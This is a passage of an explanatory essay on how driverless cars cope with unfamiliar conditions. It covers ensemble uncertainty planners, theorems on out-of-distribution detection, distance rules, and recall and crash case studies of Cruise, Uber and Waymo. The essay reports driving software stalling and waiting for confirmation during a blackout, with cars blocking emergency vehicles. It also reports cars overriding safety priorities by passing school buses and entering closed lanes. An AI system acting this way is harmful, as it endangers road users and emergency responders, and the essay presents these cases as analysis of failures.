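In the example, the variance is 9.6 for swerving left and 0.2 for slowing down. If even the chosen path has a high variance, the networks' outputs differ widely for every option, so the car should request help or use another safe fallback.

The researchers first compared planners on nuScenes recordings. In Boston, the cautious version's average path error was 3.29 metres, compared with 3.64 for a similar planner that used one network. But they could not control which scenes were in the test set, so those scenes may not have differed from the training data. So they built CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All the planners learned from an automated expert in one town without roundabouts, hills or turns at odd angles, and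 then had to drive on roads with these features. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached the destination without a crash or a traffic violation.

| Planner | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional imitation | 66 | 60 | 20 | 5 |
| Learning by cheating, from camera | 0 | 50 | 8 | 20 |
| Learning by cheating, with perfect information | 3 | 5 | 0 | 65 |
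| Deep imitative model, one network | 74 | 70 | 20 | 47 |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 69 | 75 | 6 | 51 |
| Ensemble, average | 84 | 98 | 38 | 65 |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic network | 87 | 88 | 42 | 63 |

The planner with perfect information received the exact state of the simulated world but never completed a roundabout, so its failures there came from planning, not perception. Two other planners, the deep imitative model and the camera version of learning by cheating, had completed almost all trips on an older CARLA test that reused scenarios from training.

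The planner in the row for the most optimistic network had the same kind of ensemble but chose the path with the highest score from any one network. It did worse than the other two ensemble planners on every task, so their gain came from avoiding paths that some networks scored poorly, not merely from having several networks. On odd turns, the margin over the single network is within the uncertainty of the results, but the gains on hills and roundabouts are clearer. In the busy town, the planner with perfect information did about as well as the best ensemble.

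To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes for each method and examined the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single network's measure, how low a probability it assigned to an expert driving that way, was not. At 50 km/h a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds, more than enough to stop on dry asphalt. This is some evidence against the weak claim that nobody can tell in advance where a car will fail. But the warning comes seconds before the crash, and the weak claim also covers an operator deciding months earlier whether to open a service.

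Even the best ensemble planner failed on 58 per cent of roundabout trips, so Filos and colleagues added a way to learn during use. When the networks' disagreement passed a threshold, the car handed control to an expert and then trained on what the expert did. This resembles DAgger, except that it uses the expert only when uncertainty is high. Success on the hardest tasks rose with more demonstrations, but the networks needed many of them and could lose earlier skills. The expert was also a program that was always available, which is hard to match in a driverless taxi.

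CARNOVEL did not pair each new task with a familiar version, so some of its low scores may only reflect the difficulty of roundabouts. Gerstenecker and colleagues removed much of that doubt in 2026 by building pairs of familiar and changed routes. They found that leading models' success rates still fall by more than a fifth on the changed routes, which suggests that the problem Filos and colleagues identified remains, although this result measures how well the models drive, not whether they detect that a situation is new.

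### When no alarm sounds

An ensemble could help in the earlier example of the officer hidden by a truck. If some networks have learned that the officer's order still applies when the officer is out of view, and others have learned that it lapses, their outputs will differ as soon as the truck blocks the view, and the car can wait. De Haan and colleagues used the same idea when they asked an expert about the situations where their candidate policies disagreed most. But networks with the same design and similar data often learn the same shortcut. If every network has learned that the order lapses, they will all direct the car into the junction, and the variance between their outputs will be close to zero.

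Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved in 2022 that the difficulty goes beyond ensembles. They asked whether any method can learn, from familiar examples alone, to classify familiar inputs correctly and flag unfamiliar ones. If a share $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, the error rate of a rule $h$ is

$$R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

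where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on familiar inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ is the share of unfamiliar ones it fails to flag. In their definition, a method succeeds if its error approaches that of the best available rule as the training data grow, in every situation the theory covers. They show that this requires

$$\inf_h R^\alpha(h)=(1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h)+\alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

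for every $\alpha$. In words, handling both kinds of input with one rule must cost nothing compared with using the best rule for each kind separately.

This condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. In the earlier example, an officer's raised palm means "stop" at home and "come forward" abroad. If the images are identical, a rule that flags every palm makes no errors abroad and a rule that flags none makes no errors at home, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single rule has to treat identical images alike, so its lowest possible error is the smaller of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. It should flag none if a tenth of the palms are foreign, and all of them if nine tenths are. The training data contain only palms from home and are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to tell which rule to choose.

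A detector that uses only the scene cannot detect when a familiar scene has a different meaning. It needs other information, such as a map showing that the car has crossed a border.

Fang and colleagues also prove that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never look the same. This holds when the detector chooses from a set of rules of limited flexibility, every input would be flagged by at least one rule in the set, and there is no limit on how many inputs a rule may accept as familiar. Roughly, a finite number of recordings cannot determine where the familiar region ends. For a standard kind of neural network, they show that detection without overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but the number of possible one-megapixel images with 256 shades of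 grey has about 2.4 million digits, so a guarantee of success with enough data is no reassurance in practice.

Despite the theorem, Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images when the unfamiliar ones clearly differ in both content and style, though developers should not expect one method to work everywhere. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to a measure that needs no alarm threshold. This measure is the chance that a detector rates a random familiar input as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one.

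Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think the existing theory is too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, in which one amount of data is enough for every case, from a weaker kind, in which the amount needed can vary by case. Several of the negative results become positive under the weaker definition. This is a fair reply to anyone who uses the theorem to dismiss detection altogether, but it helps a company about to open a service less, because the company would need to know which case it is in to know whether it has enough data.

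### Safety without recognition

Cars can also avoid some unfamiliar obstacles without detecting that they are unfamiliar. Lidar can pick up an obstacle that the car cannot classify, as in the example of the parade balloon. An occupancy map divides the space around the car into small cells and records which ones contain something, and the planner avoids those cells. A network that estimates occupancy from camera images depends more on training than lidar does, since it can misjudge a shape it has never seen. Geometry is also a poor guide to a drifting plastic bag, which a car can safely hit, and to deep water, which may look like a flat surface. Detecting a hazard doesn't help if the planner carries on anyway, as happened before a recall over flooded roads.

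Formal distance rules avoid the need to predict what other drivers intend. In 2017 the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed a set of them called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Its rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap of

$$d=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may still accelerate at up to $a$, and afterwards it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The front vehicle may brake at up to $b_{\max}$ at any moment, for any reason.

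With both vehicles at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of half a second, $a=2$, $b_{\min}=4$ and $b_{\max}=8$, the required gap is about 40 metres. The rear car is then safe however unusual the reason the vehicle in front brakes. A new situation can still make this gap unsafe if it breaks the assumptions. If the vehicle in front hits a bridge and stops dead, the rear car needs about 65 metres. If ice limits the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs about 95 metres even when the vehicle in front brakes normally.

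When a car cannot continue safely, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. It may stop in its lane, pull over or drive on to a better place first. A Level 4 car has to do this without a driver to take over, but it can ask for remote assistance. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Waymo's remote staff answer questions from the car in particular situations. Asking a person is sensible when the car is unsure, as long as it can wait safely and somebody is free to reply.

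### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, then pulled over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the cause. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* summarises its findings. The taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the first collision. After its own collision, it classified the impact as a side impact, so it moved to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors behind that decision: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had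 hit her, and got its own position wrong.

A rule to stop when uncertain would have helped her only if the taxi's software had registered uncertainty, and Exponent's account describes a classification that was wrong rather than uncertain. Pulling over was also a safety response, which the designers had chosen because a car stopped in traffic endangers others. To choose between stopping in place and pulling over, the car had to identify correctly what had just happened. Falling back on a minimal risk condition therefore still required a prediction about which condition carried the least risk.

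According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. Cruise said the defect could make a car try to pull over when that was "not the desired post-collision response", for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path. A rule to stay put after any collision would have stopped the car from dragging the woman, but it would be dangerous after a minor collision on a railway crossing. A better rule might let the car move only once it has positive evidence that nobody is underneath or in front of it, rather than whenever it fails to detect a person.

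California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says one reason the department gave was that the company failed to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman.

### The cars that waited in the dark

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed and wait for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

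Waymo (2026) said in a later filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some signals were dark by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, staff or others had to retrieve it by hand. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion as well as those at dark signals.

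Some of the waiting cars blocked emergency vehicles. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes a text in which the mayor told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative later conceded a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles.

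CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives a different cause: the cars lost contact with their base when mobile service failed. Lost connections may have contributed, but they don't easily explain a surge in requests, because a car without a connection cannot send one. CBS News also reports that about 70 people at a time assist Waymo's whole fleet, and that Waymo said the system was overwhelmed.

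A simplified calculation shows how that many staff could be plenty on most days and far too few on this one. Suppose 2,500 cars each need help 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another. On average, 25 need help at once, and the number almost never exceeds 45. Now suppose a power cut affects 800 of the cars and causes a fifth of those to need help at the same moment. The staff then have 160 more requests to deal with at once.

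Stopping also causes more disruption as more cars do it, and dozens of stationary taxis can close a district. A post at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. In the rule $pH>C$, $C$ measures how bad it is to stop. This depends on what the rest of the fleet is doing, so a car that considers only its own situation will set $C$ too low.

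The power cut is therefore weak evidence that Waymo's cars can't handle dark signals, since they crossed thousands of them. It is better evidence that remote assistance fails when an event makes many cars uncertain at once. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Cummings said that the federal government should make sure there are backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail.

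Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as having a blackout. Marking the region gives each car information it can't get from the view at one junction, so it can cross with fewer requests. Both fixes are specific to power cuts, though. In an earthquake, the cars might send many requests about rubble or cracked roads, and an alert that counts dark signals would miss them. A broader proposal, published by Streetsblog, would require manufacturers to demonstrate what a vehicle does when its confidence drops and to give emergency workers a reliable way to intervene. Cyprus Mail quotes Koopman as saying that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that the company can handle an earthquake properly.

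## What went wrong when driverless cars met unusual conditions on public roads?

Driverless cars have handled unusual conditions badly on several occasions, including the San Francisco power cut. US law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report the defect and the repair to NHTSA, even if every car has already received the repair as a software update. These recall filings and crash investigators' findings are the best public evidence of how the cars fail.

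### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

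The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. Hard braking could have stopped it in about 25 metres. The software labelled her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's lane.

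The software detected the danger of a collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms, so the car began to slow only 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

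Someone walking beside a bicycle combines two familiar things, which may be why the label kept changing. Even without the right label, the car would have had time to stop if it had just tracked a moving shape. But Uber's engineers had made the predicted path depend on the label and had added the delay. As in the Cruise crash five years later, the sensors detected the victim and the software then misjudged the situation.

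Uber removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. It sold its self-driving division to Aurora in 2020 without having launched a driverless service, so there is little evidence from public roads on how well these changes worked.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's early recalls followed minor collisions. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025) lists one from February 2024, after the software wrongly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle. Waymo explained that a tow truck was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and hung at an angle across two lanes. Two Waymo cars hit the pickup within minutes of each other. Tow trucks and pickups are common, but this combination was new because vehicles rarely travel in a direction they are not facing.

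The next two recalls involved more ordinary obstacles, a utility pole in 2024 and gates and chains in 2025. NHTSA officials said several of the collisions they were investigating involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

The five recalls since December 2025 concern how the cars respond to particular road conditions:

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | What the cars might do |
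|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 | December 2025 | 3,067 | Pass a stopped school bus |
| 26E026 | May 2026 | 3,791 | Slow for a flooded lane but not stop |
| 26E035 | June 2026 | 3,871 | Drive at speed into a freeway work zone |
| 26E086 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving |
| 26E087 | November 2026 | 4,488 | Move off at an intersection after an officer signals stop |

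### School buses

All US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

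The novelty was inside the driving system, since a stopped school bus is not a novel situation in any of the five senses and nothing about the buses had changed. The feature that kept cars out of the way of buses existed before the update and had not caused this behaviour. After the update, it received different predictions, and its old response to them was wrong. Engineers may therefore cause a distribution shift between two parts of a driving system when they improve one of them.

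Waymo gave a different explanation for the incident in Atlanta that started the federal investigation. According to NHTSA, the car came from a side street at a right angle to the bus and passed in front of it. Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle, as ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports. If so, the car had to infer from the rest of the scene that the bus might be letting children off.

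Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, after what it calls successful validation. The filing lists 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported five violations that month after Waymo said it had updated its software, but the update reached the cars gradually, so some may not have had it yet.

That explanation does not fit the incident on 1 December. The head of the district's police told Fox Business (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, 2025) that a Waymo had passed a bus as students were boarding. The bus had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that this was the 20th citation in Austin that school year, and that Waymo had refused the district's request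 to stop operating while students got on and off buses. The NTSB is investigating another Austin incident, from 12 January 2026, and has not yet determined the cause.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, a period that includes the summer school holidays.

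The repair did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished the repair, and the new investigation began about a year after that. Even if the repair had cut the monthly rate by two thirds, there would have been twice as many violations in the year after it as in the two months before. To judge the repair, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

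### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept driving. The defect could affect cars on any higher-speed road.

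Floods are rare, but people have recorded many of them, so this case resembles the loose dog more than the parade balloon. The filing does not explain why the car kept going after it had detected the water. The system may have given too much weight to the risk of being hit from behind if it stopped on a fast road. Slowing down is often a sensible compromise under uncertainty, but here the car still entered the water, just at a lower speed.

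Waymo first responded by changing its cars' maps and restricting where they could drive in certain weather, to keep them away from such roads. This narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not improve how they responded to water. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but told Waymo to submit an amended report describing a final remedy.

Despite these restrictions, Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets, so the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Some of those streets may have been slower than the roads the recall covered. The problem may also have continued into the autumn, since Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) mentions recent difficulties with flooding in California, without giving details.

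### Freeway work zones

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Five months later, its cars began driving into closed sections. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists one such incident in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. In each case, the car did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into a planned work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

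On 18 May, seven Waymos drove between cones and into Bay Area freeway lanes closed for construction. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride through a work zone that month. He said the car sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that police then chased it.

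According to the filing, the cars entered the work zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zones, or both. A car with the first fault might recognise the cones and still steer between them to avoid a merging lorry, for example, while a car with the second would not recognise that the lane was closed. These faults need different repairs, and the filing does not give the number of cars with each.

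Work zones are foreseeable, and Waymo included road works in its 2025 collection of rare scenes. But each site arranges its cones, signs and remaining lanes differently, so a car has to recognise a closure from a combination it may not have seen before. The Phoenix and Bay Area entries also differed. In one city the cars missed signs at a ramp, and in the other they drove between cones from the next lane, so a measure that helped with one problem would not necessarily have helped with the other.

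Waymo began a broader software repair on 16 June. The new software was better at identifying work zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also had remote staff do more when a car entered a work zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

Waymo cars began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn, so the June repair had not solved the problem. Waymo reported eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November alone, three cars entered an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries.

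Some situations caused more than one incident. Five of the six Phoenix entries happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Human drivers may read the same set of cones differently, but cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place, as the two that hit the towed pickup did.

### The police traffic break and the freeway ban

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame entries, California Highway Patrol cars were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past, and according to Rivers it briefly drove on the shoulder before the police blocked that too. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

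A police car holding back freeway traffic poses a problem similar to that of the officer at a green light. A slow vehicle ahead with free space beside it usually means that overtaking is reasonable, but in this case those cues are misleading. Such police manoeuvres are uncommon, but designers of freeway driving software can be expected to know about them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV said the cars' repeated entries into active work zones made them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. A Waymo spokesperson told Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, that the company had also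 stopped commercial freeway rides in every other market. It continued freeway testing with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway situations before the ban can be lifted. At the end of November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a fix for closed lanes and that its cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

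### The officer behind the traffic

The last recall closely matches the earlier example of an officer hidden by a truck. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives the most detailed account of Waymo's filing. On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. When the intersection seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

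The car obeyed the order only while the officer was in view, as the visibility rule predicts. TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* similarly says that the car apparently forgot the order. But the system may instead have stored the signal and let it expire after a set time, or mistaken the gap in the traffic for permission to go.

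The car also wrongly treated the intersection as clear when the obstacle was hiding an approaching vehicle. Even a driver who wrongly concluded that the officer's order no longer applied might have avoided the crash by edging forward cautiously.

Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. The public record does not yet show whether the update works. Waymo could test it by hiding officers in different ways, for different lengths of time, and by having another officer give the signal to go. Repeating only the May crash would not show whether the car had learned the binding rule or was just waiting longer.

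The update was for intersections, and Waymo completed it on the day of the traffic break. The June repair for work zones had also improved how cars respond to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detects that it may be in a work zone, and the reports of the traffic break do not mention one. A person who understands that police can override the usual rules would apply that at intersections, in work zones and during traffic breaks, while Waymo's filings describe separate repairs for intersections and work zones.

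### Did the cars fail to generalise?

Critics can reasonably interpret these events as evidence that Waymo fixed particular failures without teaching its cars to handle similar ones. Waymo changed its cars after they entered work zones in April and again after the May entries, and each time cars later entered other closures. Violations around school buses also continued after a repair that the company had validated. If a repair had given the cars a general ability to recognise closed lanes, they should have recognised a closure even when the cones were arranged differently. The DMV asked for proof across several kinds of freeway situation, which fits this concern because a repair for the Burlingame closure alone would not be enough.

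The recurrences do not prove that nothing carried over. Waymo may have prevented many other entries. Its cars also began driving on freeways in Miami in May and Austin in September, so they may have met more work zones in the autumn than in the spring. According to Potter, Waymo called the events "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept for a fault that returned after two repairs, but the company may be right that the cars usually handled such places correctly.

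Another interpretation is that the cars mishandled foreseeable conditions because their priorities conflicted. Waymo's filings support this in two cases. At school buses, the cars put not impeding another vehicle ahead of staying stopped. On freeways, according to the filing, they may have put avoiding other hazards ahead of staying out of the work zone. The flood may be a third case, because the car identified the water and continued. A human driver who understood causes perfectly could make the same mistakes by worrying too much about holding up traffic.

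SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its cars drive more aggressively so that they would be more confident. If so, the change may have contributed to some of these failures, though nobody has shown a connection. Making the cars more cautious would not necessarily solve the problem. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) examined 78 serious crashes involving driverless Waymos and found that when the cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

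One of those crashes happened in October 2025, after a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 in the rain. The car stopped because it was outside its operational design domain. There was no shoulder, so it stopped in the right lane, just past the entrance ramp. Four vehicles drove round it. The next, an SUV, hit a pickup truck in the neighbouring lane, and the truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A rule that made cars stop more readily at floods or cones could lead to more crashes like this one.

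The conflict between priorities is the better explanation of the school-bus failures, and probably of some work-zone entries. But it does not fully answer the critics, because a system may learn its priorities from data, the approach Elluswamy defends. A network might learn from ordinary traffic to move out of a bus's way, and then do the same when a bus is letting children off. That would also be a failure of projection, since the priority no longer holds in that situation. If engineers set the priority by hand, the failure would be little evidence about learning from correlations.

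### What the filings leave out

The filings rarely contain enough information to decide between these explanations. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three Waymo filings, which cover school buses, floods and work zones. The defect descriptions give some explanation but do not identify which parts of the system were learned. In its letter acknowledging the work-zone recall, NHTSA lists the faulty component only as self-driving software. Waymo writes that its system "reasoned that it should proceed" past a school bus, which could describe either a trained network or a hand-written rule.

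Recalls also give a misleading picture of which conditions cause trouble. Repeated violations at school buses are easy to notice because the buses follow known routes and carry cameras, and the school district can send its recordings to the regulator. If a car responds badly to something strange on an empty street at night, the public may never learn of it. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that even for school buses, NHTSA thought there had likely been other similar incidents. The scarcity of unprecedented events among the recalls therefore does not show that such events are harmless.

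Successes are even harder to count. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). That would make the known violations a small share of encounters, but Waymo has not published the records behind this claim. Companies also choose which clips of difficult driving to release, and usually nobody reports it when a car correctly stays behind a police roadblock.

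The cars had 24 reported work-zone and closed-lane incidents between April and November, but the filings do not include the total number of closures the cars encountered. If they encountered 2,400, they failed at 1 per cent of them, and it would be fair to doubt that they could recognise closures in general. If they encountered 240,000, the rate was 0.01 per cent, and the incidents would look like rare exceptions to a skill that usually carries over to new sites.

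These failures are limited evidence that learned systems cannot project at all, because the conditions were mostly familiar and the cars may have handled most of them well. The recalls are better evidence for the weak claim, that nobody can tell in advance where a car will fail. Waymo did not foresee that a change in prediction would send its cars past school buses, and it validated a repair that did not stop the violations. It also returned its cars to freeways after a repair that proved insufficient. In each case Waymo had the software, the driving logs and a simulator, but still learned of the remaining fault from what its cars did in traffic.

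## Does a low crash rate show that a car can cope with the unexpected?

Crash rates, unlike recall filings, take uneventful miles into account, and Waymo's cars have much lower crash rates than human drivers. Waymo answers its critics by arguing that its cars can handle many of the challenging situations people face, because otherwise their crash rates would not be so much lower.

### The Insurance Institute study

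The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research body. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crashes of driverless Waymos from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same four urban areas.

The raw numbers are not comparable. During those years, companies had to tell NHTSA about any physical contact, even a scraped undercarriage. People generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or causes about $1,000 of damage, and around half of all crashes go unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents, and removed those that weren't really crashes, happened off public roads or involved a person driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, counting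 "maybe" as yes. This left 159 crashes, 64 of them involving driverless Waymos. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
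| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The human figures cover 222 billion miles. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60 to 75 per cent, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The Austin result, however, means almost nothing because it rests on so few crashes. Waymo had two there, and human drivers would have had about 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent lower than the human rate, and with one more, 55 per cent higher.

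Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than the human rate, and its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 per cent less often. They had three crashes with cyclists, slightly more than the human rate predicts. That is too few to judge, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate.

Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so the researchers also excluded freeways from the human figures. Freeways accounted for about 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that the cars did more of their driving on slow streets, but no mileage data exist to check this or correct for it. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to injure. It is also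 subjective to judge from a written description whether someone would have called the police, though earlier studies using other methods reached similar results.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles on ordinary streets in five cities up to June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than its human benchmark of 3.77. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, based on about three Waymo crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 per cent less frequent. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, so the lower injury rate cannot be mostly due to Waymo's cars sometimes driving empty.

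The size of the reduction depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo raises its benchmark by nearly half to allow for unreported injury crashes. It also gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, whereas the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Both adjustments are reasonable, and Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was still 76 per cent below the IIHS benchmark, which makes neither adjustment. However, that result rests on only five crashes.

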